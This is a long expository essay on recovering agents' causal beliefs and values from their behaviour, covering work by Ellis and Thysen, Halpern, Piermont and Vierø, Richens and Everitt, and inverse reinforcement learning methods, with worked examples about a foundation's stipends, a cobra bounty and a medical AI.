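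Ellis and Thysen's graphs, like Schenone's, describe beliefs in less detail than Halpern and Piermont's equations, so they do not show which children the trustees think a stipend would help. A missing arrow in Ellis and Thysen's graphs means only that the agent treats two variables as independent once it knows the right third variable. Ellis and Thysen suggest picturing the agent as estimating an equation for each variable from its supposed direct causes, but the agent's predictions would still depend only on the graph and the frequencies in the data.

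The method requires the observer to control what the agent sees, and the agent to accept the data without changing its graph. That is feasible in a laboratory with imaginary treatments, but it would be harder with trustees, who have views about their own district and might reasonably reject a dataset in which attendance is unrelated to learning. Ellis and Thysen also recommend the approach for checking whether people use the causal model they describe when asked.

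### When the agent produces its own data

Like the dieter, a doctor may learn mainly from her own patients. In Ellis and Thysen's example, one treatment always prevents the disease but causes plaques. The other often fails, and patients may then develop plaques. The doctor believes that treatments affect health only through plaques. If she usually prescribes the worse treatment, most of her patients with plaques are ill, so she avoids the better one because it causes plaques. If she usually prescribes the better treatment, most of her patients with plaques are healthy, and she sees no reason to change. With their numbers, she could settle on giving the worse treatment almost never, about a third of the time or almost always.

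Three doctors with the same graph, the same values and the same options can therefore behave in three different ways indefinitely. An observer would probably infer that they disagreed about something, when they differ only in what they happened to prescribe early on.

Adding an option can also make an agent choose an existing one more often. In another of their examples, three treatments are equally good for health, but one creates a chance correlation between plaques and health among the doctor's patients. When she starts using a third treatment with the opposite correlation, the two correlations cancel out, and she prescribes one of the original treatments more often. Statistical models in which each option has its own utility plus a random error do not allow this, so an observer who used one would misinterpret her choices.

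Ellis and Thysen apply the same reasoning to a firm that rarely hires minority workers. The firm may dislike employing them, or it may be wrong about what makes workers productive. If it thinks only education matters, and education predicts productivity better among the majority workers it mostly employs, its own hiring can strengthen that belief. Scholarships for minority students might change the hiring of a firm that cares about education but not of one that acts on dislike.

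### Beliefs held in reserve

The agents in Spiegler's work and in Ellis and Thysen's never give up their causal graphs. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø describe an agent that can give up its graph. It assigns probabilities to several causal models, each with its own equations. In each period, chance determines the context, and the agent intervenes and observes some of the variables. It knows how likely each context is but not which model is true.

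After an observation o, the agent raises the probability of models that made o likely:

new P(M) = P(M) × P(o | M) / Σ P(M′) × P(o | M′),

where the sum runs over all the models M′ it considers. For example, trustees might give equal probability to a model in which a child attends with a stipend 90% of the time and one in which the child attends only 50% of the time. After seeing one child with a stipend attend, they would give the first model a probability of 0.45 / 0.70, or about 0.64.

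This rule fails if the observation is impossible under every model the agent considers, because the denominator is then zero. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø therefore give the agent a conditional probability system, which specifies a probability distribution for every set of models that the evidence might leave possible. If an observation rules out everything the agent believed, the agent switches to the distribution for the models that could have produced the observation. The agent needn't know in advance what it would then believe, because these distributions are the analyst's description of how it would react.

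The first example is a story from British colonial India, where a governor offers a bounty for dead cobras. He believes the bounty will make people hunt and that hunting will reduce the number of snakes, but he does not consider that people might breed snakes for the money. In the true model, some of the bred snakes escape. The snake population is 0, 1 or 2. Each added level lowers the governor's utility by 2, and offering the bounty lowers it by 1.

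| | Snakes he expects | Payoff he expects | Actual snakes | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty | 0 | −1 | 2 | −5 |
| No bounty | 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 |

His model cannot explain the higher population, so he turns to his reserve beliefs, which in the example are correct, and withdraws the bounty.

The other example is an imaginary tribe whose members perform a ritual before dawn every day because they believe the sun would not rise otherwise. They expect a payoff of 9 if they perform it and 0 if they don't. The sun rises, as they predicted, so they have no reason to change their minds. Their reserve beliefs are correct too, and skipping the ritual once would make them adopt the true model. But their present beliefs give them no reason to skip it.

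### What stable behaviour shows

The tribe is in what Halpern, Piermont and Vierø call a steady state. Its action is the best one according to its beliefs, and the results leave those beliefs unchanged. The governor also reaches a steady state once he withdraws the bounty. An observer who looked only at whether behaviour had settled could not tell which of them had the right causal model.

The dieter keeps his false belief by ignoring the evidence against his graph, while the tribe would accept evidence against its false belief but never produces any. Spiegler's definition of personal equilibrium assumes that an agent occasionally takes each action by accident, and a single accident would be enough to correct the tribe's belief. So the foundation paying every family a stipend every year for twenty years is weak evidence that stipends work, or that the trustees have tested whether they do.

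If the context never varies and the true model is among those the agent could come to believe, the agent always reaches a steady state, because each change of belief eliminates at least one of finitely many models. When contexts vary at random, an agent may never settle. In an example by Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, an agent chooses between left and right each period and considers only two models. In the first, right succeeds 75% of the time and left 50%, and in the second these figures are reversed. In fact both succeed 50% of the time. While the agent keeps choosing right, each success multiplies the odds in favour of the first model by 1.5, and each failure halves them. Since successes and failures are equally common, the odds fall over time and the agent switches to left. It later switches back to right for the same reason, and continues to alternate.

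The agent will keep switching forever without observing anything it thought impossible, so it never consults its reserve beliefs. An observer might think that it likes variety or is choosing at random. A record of results as well as choices would help the observer, because this agent tends to switch after failures.

### What a change of action shows

The governor withdrew the bounty after he saw more snakes. If his values stayed the same, his beliefs must have changed, and we can use his payoffs to bound what he expected before and after. He offered the bounty because he expected it to lower the snake population by at least half a level, which is worth 1 to him and so covers the cost. He withdrew it because he now expected a reduction of at most half a level. He may have discovered the breeding, but he could also have concluded that the hunters were lazy, without thinking the bounty had made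 things worse.

The inference also depends on his values and costs staying the same. He originally expected the bounty to save him 2, so even with the same beliefs he would have withdrawn it if its cost had risen above 2. The cost may well have risen at the same time, since people who breed cobras bring in more heads.

An observer cannot learn which beliefs an agent would fall back on until something surprises the agent. Another governor might have decided that the population would have grown even more without the bounty, and doubled the bounty. The two governors would have behaved identically until the surprise, so an observer could not have used their earlier choices to tell them apart.

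An agent may have learned something even if its action does not change. If the foundation's trustees come to believe that stipends raise attendance by 20 percentage points instead of 40, but still think stipends are the best option they can afford, they will keep paying them.

People may also revise their beliefs less thoroughly than the updating rule requires. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø cite work by the psychologist Neil Bramley and colleagues, who argue that people keep a single causal model and make small changes to it, such as adding or reversing a link. If so, a change of action may reveal a change in one link while the rest of the agent's model stays as wrong as before.

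### Acting in order to learn

An agent that expects to choose again has a further reason to act, which is to find out what works. In *Unintended Consequences*, the value of an action is

expected utility now + δ × expected value of the best next action, given what the agent will have learned,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that shows how much the agent cares about the next period compared with this one.

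Suppose stipends are worth 5 a year to the foundation for certain. Teacher training is worth 8 a year if it works and 0 if it does not, and one year is enough to find out. With δ = 0.9, paying stipends for ever is worth 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50. Trying training first is worth 80 if it works, and 0 + 0.9 × 50 = 45 if it does not. If the trustees think it works with probability p, they try it when

80p + 45(1 − p) ≥ 50,

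so p need only be at least 1/7. Trustees who cared only about this year's results would need 8p ≥ 5, so p would have to be at least 5/8.

An observer who overlooks the value of learning may therefore greatly overestimate the trustees' confidence in training. If the observer knows that they give it only a 20% chance of success, he or she will instead overestimate how much they value its results. A programme with that chance of success would have to be worth 25 a year, instead of 8, to justify one year on its own.

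The formal definition of an action helps here because it includes both the intervention and the variables the agent will observe afterwards. If the foundation trains teachers in a few schools and pays for tests there and in similar schools without training, it probably wants to learn something. If it would have cancelled the programme on learning that nobody could measure the results, it was acting for the information. The trial also shows that the trustees were uncertain. The governor, by contrast, is certain of his causal model, so he sees no value in exploring and chooses the bounty only for its immediate payoff.

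Some agents also allow for surprises they can't describe. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø model this with two quantities, the agent's estimate of how likely each action is to produce something inexplicable and the value v* it places on discovering it. The agent takes a poor action for the sake of a surprise only when its familiar options are poor too. These quantities are hard for an observer to infer, because a high enough v* can explain almost any strange choice.

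An agent may even experiment forever. When contexts vary at random, it can remain in a steady state where it repeats an action that it knows is not the best for immediate results, because it thinks the action might show which causal model is true. If the action cannot show this, the agent learns nothing and tries again. An observer who saw ten years of such trials would have good reason to think, wrongly, that the agent valued the action for its own sake.

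## If we know what the agent wants, can we recover its causal beliefs?

If an observer already knows what each result is worth to the foundation's trustees, the observer can no longer explain a choice by raising a probability and lowering the matching utility. Whatever the utilities leave unexplained must come from what the trustees believe about causes. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, show that when the utilities are known, and under strong assumptions, an agent's choices determine a whole causal model. Their method is to find the point at which the agent's choice changes.

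### Finding the point of indifference

An official gives out school places by lot. A child gets a place and attends (X = 1) with probability q, and otherwise stays at home (X = 0). Later the child takes a reading test and either passes (Y = 1) or fails (Y = 0). A trustee who knows q can take a gamble that pays 1 if the child passes, or a sure payment of 0.3. She cares only about the payment, and the observer knows this. Her expected utility from the gamble is

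q × P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) + (1 − q) × P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)).

Suppose she thinks a child who stays at home cannot pass, so the second term is zero. She takes the sure payment when q is low and the gamble when q is high. If she switches at q = 0.5, the two options are equally good for her at that point:

0.5 × P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.3

So she believes that a child who gets a place has a 0.6 chance of passing. This is a belief about an intervention, because places are assigned by lot, so attendance carries no information about the parents.

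The observer doesn't have to assume how likely the trustee thinks a child kept at home is to pass. Richens and Everitt mix the intervention of interest with one whose result is already known because it sets every relevant variable. For example, the official keeps the child at home with probability q and otherwise awards a pass. The gamble is then worth q × P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) + (1 − q). A trustee who thinks the child cannot pass from home switches at q = 0.7, and one who gives the child a 0.1 chance switches at about 0.78.

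The two chances, 0.6 and 0, differ, so the trustee treats attendance as a cause of passing. Suppose a similar mixture shows that she gives the child a 0.24 chance of passing when nobody interferes. If attendance and passing have no common cause, she must think the child attends with probability 0.24 / 0.6 = 0.4. The post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the same intuition for the general case. An agent that keeps control of its utility whatever happens must know how the direct causes of utility work, then how their causes work, and so on up the graph.

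Richens and Everitt locate the switch by drawing q at random many times and counting how often the agent picks each option. If the agent never makes a mistake, repeatedly halving the interval is quicker, and ten choices are enough to find the switch to within a thousandth. For agents that choose partly at random, Levine lists the number of choices needed as an open problem.

### Why the observer has to know the utility

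Suppose the observer is wrong about the prize, and winning is worth 2 to the trustee because she also enjoys being right. Her switch at q = 0.5 now means

0.5 × P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) × 2 = 0.3,

so she believes the chance of passing is 0.3. The same choice fits a prize worth 1 and a belief of 0.6, a prize worth 2 and a belief of 0.3, or a prize worth 6 and a belief of 0.1. Only the product is fixed.

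The observer needs to know how much the prize is worth compared with the sure payment. Doubling both values would change nothing, since the unit of utility is arbitrary. An observer who can also set the test result at random could measure this relative value. That is the reverse problem, in which the observer infers values from known beliefs.

Assuming the wrong utility sometimes produces an impossible probability, which reveals the error. If the prize is worth 2 and the trustee believes the chance of passing is 0.8, she switches at about q = 0.19. An observer who thinks the prize is worth 1 would then calculate a probability of 1.6. With a smaller error or a more pessimistic trustee, the calculated probability would be wrong but still plausible.

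### From two bets to a whole causal model

Richens and Everitt generalise the method to any causal influence diagram with one decision and one utility. They make four assumptions:

- The observer knows the utility function and the list of variables, which includes every common cause.
- The decision does not affect any variable that affects utility. The trustee's bet meets this condition, since it does not change how well the child reads.
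- No option is best in every possible state of the environment. Otherwise the agent could always choose it and would not need to know anything.
- The agent chooses as well as possible under every local intervention and every mixture of them, and it knows which one is in force.

A local intervention replaces a variable's value with a function of that value. It can set the variable to a constant, shift it by a fixed amount or flip it from 0 to 1. Hiding information from the agent also counts. Richens and Everitt leave out interventions such as "make attendance depend on test results", because these would create a cycle if test results already depend on attendance. An observer who hasn't yet found the graph can't know whether they do.

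Their Theorem 1 states that, for almost all such diagrams, the agent's policies determine the causal graph and the joint probability distribution of all variables that influence utility. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible probabilities and utilities. One kind of exception occurs when a variable changes the spread of the test scores but not their average, and the agent cares only about the average.

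The theorem lets an observer learn a lot by watching only the agent's decisions. In one of Richens and Everitt's examples, a doctor decides whether to prescribe a pain medicine. Its benefit depends on two diseases that nobody can observe directly, but each has a treatment that cures it. An observer can cure the diseases in different proportions of patients, watch when the doctor's prescriptions change, and work out from this how common each disease is and whether one causes the other.

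The method also recovers variables that matter only as clues. If the doctor relies on a symptom that is harmless in itself, the symptom influences utility through the decision, so it appears in the recovered graph. Side effects such as shop sales do not appear in the graph, as in Halpern and Piermont's framework.

An agent cannot meet these demands by learning correlations alone. School records in which attendance and test results rise together are consistent with either one causing the other. A trustee who responds correctly both when someone changes attendance and when someone changes the results must know from some other source which causes which. Richens and Everitt conclude that an agent that adapts this well has solved a causal discovery problem, whether or not its designers intended it to.

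### Agents that fall short of the best choice

We can't expect an agent to choose perfectly, so Richens and Everitt also consider an agent whose regret, its loss compared with the best policy, is at most δ under every intervention. Suppose the trustee's regret is at most 0.03, and the observer sees her switch at q = 0.5. The expected values of the gamble and the sure payment must be within 0.03 of each other there, so the chance of passing is between 0.54 and 0.66.

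In general, the error in each recovered probability grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. This error also affects the graph. Suppose the trustee's other choices put the chance of passing with a newly trained teacher between 0.58 and 0.70. This range overlaps the first, so the observer cannot tell whether training affects the chance of passing. Richens and Everitt leave an arrow out unless the ranges are clearly apart, so their graph can miss weak causes but contains no false ones.

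In a test on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden binary variables, the simulated agent chose at random whenever the worse option was within its regret limit. With a limit of 30% of the usual difference in expected utility between the two options, the method still found the right direction of the arrow between the variables about 90% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This is encouraging, but the environments were about as small as possible, and the agents were built to stay within the regret limit, so the test does not show that trained systems or people do so.

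Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose with low regret for any utility function over the same variables. An agent could therefore use a model it learned while pursuing one goal to pursue a quite different one.

### When the decision changes the environment

The foundation's stipends do not meet the second assumption, because they work by changing whether children attend. This is an example of mediation, in which a decision affects utility through other variables. *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026) gives the example of a sprinkler controller that gains utility when the lawn is damp and loses some when water is wasted. Both the controller's decision and the rain affect the lawn. An earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025), mentions self-driving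 cars, which alter the traffic they drive in.

Richens and Everitt expected their theorems to extend to such cases, since they had used the assumption mainly to simplify the proofs. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove that an agent which adapts to changes in its environment must have learned the causal model in these cases too. Their algorithm works from the agent's optimal policies and can use causal knowledge the observer already has. They also give conditions under which an observer can recover the full model from one such agent, and even work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

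Some conditions are necessary, as the example of the foundation shows. Its trustees value a child's learning at 10 and pay 1 for a stipend. They believe the stipend raises a child's chance of attending school by 0.4, and that attending raises the chance of learning by 0.5. Suppose that with probability 1 − q a new law will put every child in school anyway. The stipend is then worth q × 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 2q, so the trustees stop paying for it when q falls below 0.5.

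The observer learns from this switch that the product of the two beliefs is 0.2. Trustees who thought that stipends raise attendance by 0.25 and that attendance raises learning by 0.8 would switch at the same point. Further local interventions don't help separate the two beliefs, because setting attendance or learning to a constant removes the stipend's effect, and flipping either of them only reverses it.

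The difficulty arises because a stipend costs the same whether or not the child learns. Suppose a sponsor pays the foundation a bonus of 3 for every child who receives a stipend and learns. Under the law, all children attend, so paying a stipend is worth it only if 3 × P(L = 1 | do(A = 1)) is at least 1. The observer can mix in an intervention that prevents learning. Trustees who believe that attending children learn half the time will stop paying when the probability that the mixture leaves learning unaffected falls below 2/3, and this threshold isolates their belief about learning. Utility functions with fixed costs are exceptions that occupy zero volume in the space of all possible utility functions, but fixed costs are common in real budgets.

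### Agents that can follow many instructions

The observer can also leave the environment alone and vary the goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that act on instructions. An instruction can contain a series of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between two such series. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The observer tries to recover the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

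The algorithm gives the agent either-or tasks. For example, one could tell a robot to press a button to show whether it will aim for at most k jams or more than k jams, then pull a lever 100 times. A competent robot picks the likelier result. If it switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches about 30, the lever jams about 30% of the time.

The agent need not be perfect. Suppose its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in recovering a probability P is at most

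√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.5, we can recover the probability to within 0.1 from an optimal agent given instructions with 51 sub-goals. If the agent achieves only a quarter of the best success rate, we need 201 sub-goals for the same accuracy. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. With 51 sub-goals and P = 0.001, even an optimal agent could be wrong by 0.006, six times the probability, so it may know almost nothing about events this rare. In the paper's experiments, the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, even for agents that strongly violated the competence assumption.

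The instructions must be long. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results reveals nothing useful about these probabilities, even if it is optimal. Its choices show which action is more likely to work, but not whether the chances are 2% and 1% or 90% and 80%. In the trustee's case, the official's lot provided a known probability for comparison. Here the long series of sub-goals provides the basis for comparison.

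*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the environment or act partly at random, and shows that a model can be recovered even from less general agents. These models predict which state follows an action but, unlike a causal graph, do not show which features of the old state produced which features of the new one.

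### The true causes or the agent's beliefs?

Regret depends on results in the real environment, so an agent with low regret under every intervention reveals the true causal model. Whether it also reveals what the agent believes is a separate matter. The trustee's switch at q = 0.5 supports different conclusions under different assumptions:

| What the observer assumes about the trustee | What the switch shows |
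|---|---|
| She does as well as possible under every lottery | A child who attends has a 0.6 chance of passing |
| She maximises expected utility according to her own causal model | She believes the chance is 0.6 |

Suppose the real chance is 0.9. The best policy is then to take the gamble whenever q is above 1/3, but she waits until q reaches 0.5. Just below that point, she turns down a gamble worth almost 0.45 for a payment of 0.3. An observer who assumed only that she acts on her own model would still infer her beliefs correctly, but would be wrong about how well children learn if they also assumed that her policy was the best one.

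An agent's behavior can also reveal causal relationships that the agent has no beliefs about. Richens and Everitt note that the doctor in their example could adapt to each new group of patients by prescribing at random for a while and seeing who feels better. The prescriptions the doctor settled on would then reveal how the two diseases are related, even if the doctor had never heard of either. Similarly, Levine points out that the theorem doesn't establish whether the agent represents the model internally. Richens and colleagues assume that their agents are competent, but not that they are rational.

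Recovering false beliefs requires a stronger assumption about the agent's psychology. The observer must assume that a single causal model guides the agent's choices under all the interventions, and that the agent picks what is best according to that model. The observer cannot verify this from the agent's performance, because an agent with false beliefs performs badly by definition. The observer can at least check for consistency, since each inferred probability should be the same whichever known intervention is mixed in. Ceriscioli treats learning the beliefs of suboptimal agents as a separate line of research from learning the true structure, and suggests that this research could show which parts of the environment an agent considers safe to manipulate.

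### What one environment reveals about another

The theorems so far require observing the agent under a huge range of interventions. More often, the observer has records from one environment and wants to know what the agent will do in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, by Bellot, Richens and Everitt, works out how much the observer can infer from such records. It assumes that the agent maximises a known utility according to its own causal model and is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the results of each of its decisions in the observed environment.

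In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, which we'll call the new drug and the old drug, and wants patients to recover (Y = 1). Of every five patients, two have healthy blood pressure (Z = 1) whichever drug they take. Both of them recover with the new drug, but only one does with the old drug. Of the other three, one recovers whichever drug they take. The hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who also take a medicine that gives them all healthy blood pressure.

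The new drug looks like the obvious choice, since it works better for patients with healthy blood pressure. But the patients who had it naturally may differ from the rest in other ways. The AI could hold either of two causal models, both of which fit all the records:

| | New drug | Old drug |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery now, under either model | 60% | 40% |
| Recovery with healthy blood pressure for all, model 1 | 80% | 20% |
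| Recovery with healthy blood pressure for all, model 2 | 40% | 80% |

An AI with model 1 would choose the new drug, and an AI with model 2 the old one.

The records do set limits, and the derivation is short. For patients whose blood pressure is already healthy, the medicine changes nothing, so their results stay as they are. For everyone else, the AI might believe anything from no recoveries to all recoveries. For each drug, therefore,

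P(Z = 1, Y = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1 | do(Z = 1)) ≤ P(Z = 1, Y = 1) + P(Z = 0).

The recovery rate the AI expects must be between 40% and 100% for the new drug, and between 20% and 80% for the old one. The new drug's advantage over the old could therefore be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the old drug's advantage over the new as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Since either drug could have the higher recovery rate, the observer can't rule out either one.

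The observer can exclude an option when its upper limit is below another option's lower limit. Bellot, Richens and Everitt prove that no method can exclude more options from such records, because whenever the limits overlap, some internal model that fits the data makes the option in question the better one. If the agent also sees a symptom before it decides, the limits get wider, since the patients whose blood pressure changes might all develop that symptom or might all lose it.

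Predictions are easier when the new environment resembles the old one. Suppose 90% of children in a district already attend school, whether the foundation pays stipends or trains teachers. If it trains teachers, 80% of all children attend and learn, compared with 40% if it pays stipends. Then the government makes school compulsory. Trustees who want only learning must now expect at least 80% of children to learn with training and at most 50% with stipends, even if every child the law brings in learns. The observer doesn't need to know anything more about the trustees' causal model to predict that they will choose training.

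This prediction fails if the trustees are wrong about the results they already get. Spiegler's dieter is not grounded, because he expects a useless supplement to improve his health, so limits calculated from his actual health records may not contain what he believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt prove that even when an AI is grounded, an observer cannot infer from its behaviour alone whether it considers its own decisions fair or harmful.

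## How do statistical methods estimate beliefs and values together?

An observer who knew what each bet was worth to the trustee could work out her causal beliefs from a few well-chosen lotteries. Someone studying a real foundation usually knows neither its beliefs nor its values, and has only a yearly record of its situation, its actions and what happened next. Statisticians calculate how probable that record would be under each combination of beliefs and values, and look for the combination that makes it most probable.

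### Decisions in sequence

Economists and computer scientists usually describe repeated choices as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, and gets a reward r(s, a). The next state s′ depends only on s and a. The discount factor β, like δ earlier, is the weight on the next step's reward relative to this one's. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

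The agent's causal beliefs are transition probabilities, where p(s′ | s, a) is the probability the agent gives to ending up in state s′ if it takes action a in state s. Since the agent sets a itself, this is a belief about an intervention and could be written as P(s′ | s, do(a)). These probabilities contain less information than a causal graph, as do the models that Richens and colleagues recover from general agents.

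Suppose attendance in a district is either high (s = 1) or low (s = 0) each year, and the foundation either pays stipends (a = 1) or keeps its money (a = 0). A year of high attendance is worth v to the trustees and the stipends cost 1, so r(s, a) = vs − a. The trustees believe that stipends raise the chance of high attendance next year by d, whether attendance is high or low now.

The value of an action is its reward plus the discounted value of where the agent expects it to lead:

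Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) × V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states, and V(s′) is the value of being in s′ and choosing in the usual way from then on. Under noisy rationality, the policy is

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′), with V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a′),

where both sums run over the available actions. These formulas measure utility in units of the noise, so an agent with more at stake makes fewer slips. We'll assume the observer knows that the stipends cost 1 in these units.

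In the foundation's case, the choice between paying and keeping looks the same whether attendance is high or low. A district with high attendance is therefore worth exactly v more than one without, and the advantage of paying is

Q(s, 1) − Q(s, 0) = βvd − 1.

With β = 0.9, v = 5 and d = 0.4, this is 0.8, so the trustees pay with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.8), or about 69%.

### The joint likelihood

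The record contains two kinds of event, the agent's actions and the changes of state that follow them. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) give each its own factor. Apart from the probability of the first state, the probability of a record is

Π π(a_t | s_t) × P(s_t+1 | s_t, a_t),

where the product runs over all steps t, and P stands for the real transition probabilities instead of the believed ones. The formula has three sets of unknowns: the agent's rewards, its beliefs about transitions, and the real transitions. Rewards and beliefs appear only in the first factor, because the agent uses both to choose. The real transitions appear only in the second.

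To find the most probable combination, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Guess the rewards, the beliefs and the real transition probabilities.
2. Work out Q by starting from any values and applying its equation repeatedly until the numbers stop changing.
3. Use Q to calculate the probability of each recorded action, and multiply in the probabilities of the recorded changes of state.
4. Adjust the guess in the direction that makes the record more probable, and return to step 2.

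Herman and colleagues prove that step 2 always arrives at the same Q for a given guess, but more than one guess can fit the record. As with the trustee's gamble, the choices determine only a product, here v × d, so v = 5 with d = 0.4 and v = 10 with d = 0.2 give the same probability to any record of choices. The second factor doesn't distinguish these guesses either, because it concerns how well stipends work, not how well the trustees think they work.

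Even the estimate of how well stipends work depends on an assumption. Rawat and Rust explain that when economists attribute apparently random choices to a factor only the agent sees, they also assume that this factor has no effect on the next state, given the present state and the action. If the trustees pay stipends mainly where they have met keen parents, attendance will rise afterwards for reasons unrelated to the money, and the observer will overestimate the effect of stipends.

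### Four ways to get one answer

In their experiments, Herman and colleagues assumed that the agent's beliefs were correct, which merges two of the three sets of unknowns. The agent's choices then provide evidence about the real transitions, including ones nobody has recorded. For example, a walker who always goes around a forest, even though the direct route is shorter, probably expects the forest to be slow to cross. If walkers know their terrain, this is evidence that the forest really is slow to cross, even if the observer never sees anyone enter it.

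The test used a simulated traveller on a grid drawn from a satellite image. Moves succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% of the time in the forest. The traveller's reward depended on the brightness of the image, which favoured roads, and on reaching the goal. The method had to estimate two reward weights and 45 transition parameters. It needed far fewer recorded journeys than two earlier methods, one of which estimated the transitions first and then treated them as known. It also did better when Herman and colleagues applied the estimated rewards and transitions to a second satellite image. But the simulated traveller knew the true transition probabilities, so the test does not show whether the method can recover a false belief.

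In 2018, Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine assumed that a person who controls a system poorly is acting sensibly on a mistaken idea of how the system responds. They estimated that idea from the person's actions in tasks whose goals the researchers already knew. They could then use it to infer what the person wanted in a new task, as long as the person still held the same mistaken idea.

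Inverse rational control, an approach from neuroscience, also allows for agents that can't see the whole state. The researcher assumes that the agent chooses optimally according to its own, possibly wrong, model of the task, and searches a predefined family of such models for ones that fit the agent's behavior. The narrower the family, the more likely it is that only one model fits.

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, neither assume that beliefs are correct nor leave them free. They use a prior that favours beliefs under which the recorded changes of state were likely. The method then maximises

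average of log π(a | s) + λ × average of log p(s′ | s, a),

where p is the agent's believed transition probability and the averages run over the record. The number λ expresses how accurate the observer thinks the agent's beliefs are. At zero, the real transitions have no bearing on the estimated beliefs, and as λ grows, the estimated beliefs approach the observed frequencies.

Wei and colleagues point out that without some such restriction, nobody can distinguish a high reward from false optimism about an action's effects, and they claim only that the prior eases this problem to some extent. The foundation example shows that the help can be limited. Suppose stipends really raise the chance of high attendance by 0.4, but the trustees believe the effect is 0.2 and value high attendance at 10. Every pair of d and v with a product of 2 fits their choices equally well, so the method picks the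 pair that maximizes the second term of the formula, which is largest when d is 0.4. For any λ above zero, it therefore estimates v as 5 rather than 10. The size of λ matters only if something restricts the rewards. For example, if the observer knows that v is at least 8, d must be at most 0.25 to best fit the choices but 0.4 to best fit the observed frequencies, and λ determines the compromise.

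The table shows what an observer would infer about these trustees under each assumption.

| What the observer assumes | Inferred value of high attendance | Inferred belief about the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing links the trustees' beliefs to the real effect | Any v | 2 / v |
| The trustees' beliefs are correct | 5 | 0.4 |
| The trustees' beliefs are probably accurate, and v could be anything | 5 | 0.4 |
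| High attendance is worth 10 | 10 | 0.2 |

Only the last row is right, and it is right because the observer already knew half of the answer.

Wei and colleagues mainly wanted to train a controller that performs well using only recorded data, and theirs outperformed the leading methods of the time on tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. When λ is large, the estimated transitions match the data where data exist. Elsewhere, the method makes them unfavourable to the controller, which learns to avoid unrecorded situations. This caution is useful in a robot, but it means that the estimated beliefs about untried actions partly reflect how the method works, so they are weak evidence of what the expert thought.

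### What it takes to identify the rewards

Rawat and Rust show that the mapping from rewards, beliefs and discount factor to a policy has no unique inverse. With two states and two actions, there are nine unknowns: four rewards, four free transition probabilities and one discount factor. The policy supplies only two numbers, the probability of paying when attendance is high and the probability of paying when it is low.

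Economists usually reduce the number of unknowns in three steps. First, they assume rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the real transition probabilities, which they can estimate from the record. This settles four unknowns. They often take the discount factor as known too, which leaves four rewards. Then they either give the rewards a formula with few parameters, like vs − a, or assume that they already know the reward of one action in each state. The second option leaves two unknown rewards, which the two numbers in the policy are just enough to determine.

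A seemingly harmless assumption in the last step can produce estimated rewards that fit the trustees' behaviour perfectly but are wrong. Suppose the observer assumes that keeping the money gives the trustees a reward of zero in every state. Because the trustees pay 69% of the time whether attendance is high or low, the calculation yields a reward of 0.8 for paying in both states. The observer would conclude that the trustees enjoy handing out stipends and don't care about attendance. This conclusion is mistaken because the assumption rules out the possibility that the trustees value high attendance in a year when the foundation doesn't pay.

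Treating a reward as known is easier to defend in some settings. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang of people who read fiction in instalments. Readers can stop at any point, and it is reasonable to suppose that someone who has given up a story gets nothing more from it. By fixing that reward at zero, the researchers could separate how much a reader enjoyed an instalment from how much the reader looked forward to the next one.

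Many recent methods train a neural network directly on recorded sequences of state, action and next state, without estimating transition probabilities. This lets them handle far more states than older methods could. Rawat and Rust stress that these methods still implicitly assume rational expectations. The methods use the recorded next states in place of what the agent expected, so an agent's false beliefs will distort the results whether the method uses a large network or a small table.

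If the observer knows the rewards instead, they can use the same equations to estimate beliefs. Rawat and Rust's main example is a 2025 study of professional tennis by Axel Anderson, Jeremy Rosen, Rust and Kin-Ping Wong. The state is the score within a game, and the action is the direction of the serve. A server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. The researchers fixed those rewards and used a formula that limits how the transition probabilities can vary, which let them estimate how each server believed serve direction affects the chance of winning. They attribute the servers' departures from the best strategy to distorted beliefs.

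Tennis is a favourable case because few people doubt that professionals want to win. But if a player also wanted to spare a sore shoulder, anyone using a method that allowed only for the wish to win would wrongly attribute the player's choices to a strange belief about where serves succeed. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that there is still little work on agents who optimise imperfectly, or on how to tell an inability to optimise from irrational beliefs.

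### Predictions that do not need a unique answer

Accounts B and V agreed about what the trustees would do if training became more expensive. Rawat and Rust cite work by Myrto Kalouptsidi and colleagues, and more recently by Lars van der Laan and colleagues, showing more generally that some predictions about changed circumstances can be identified from data even when the rewards cannot.

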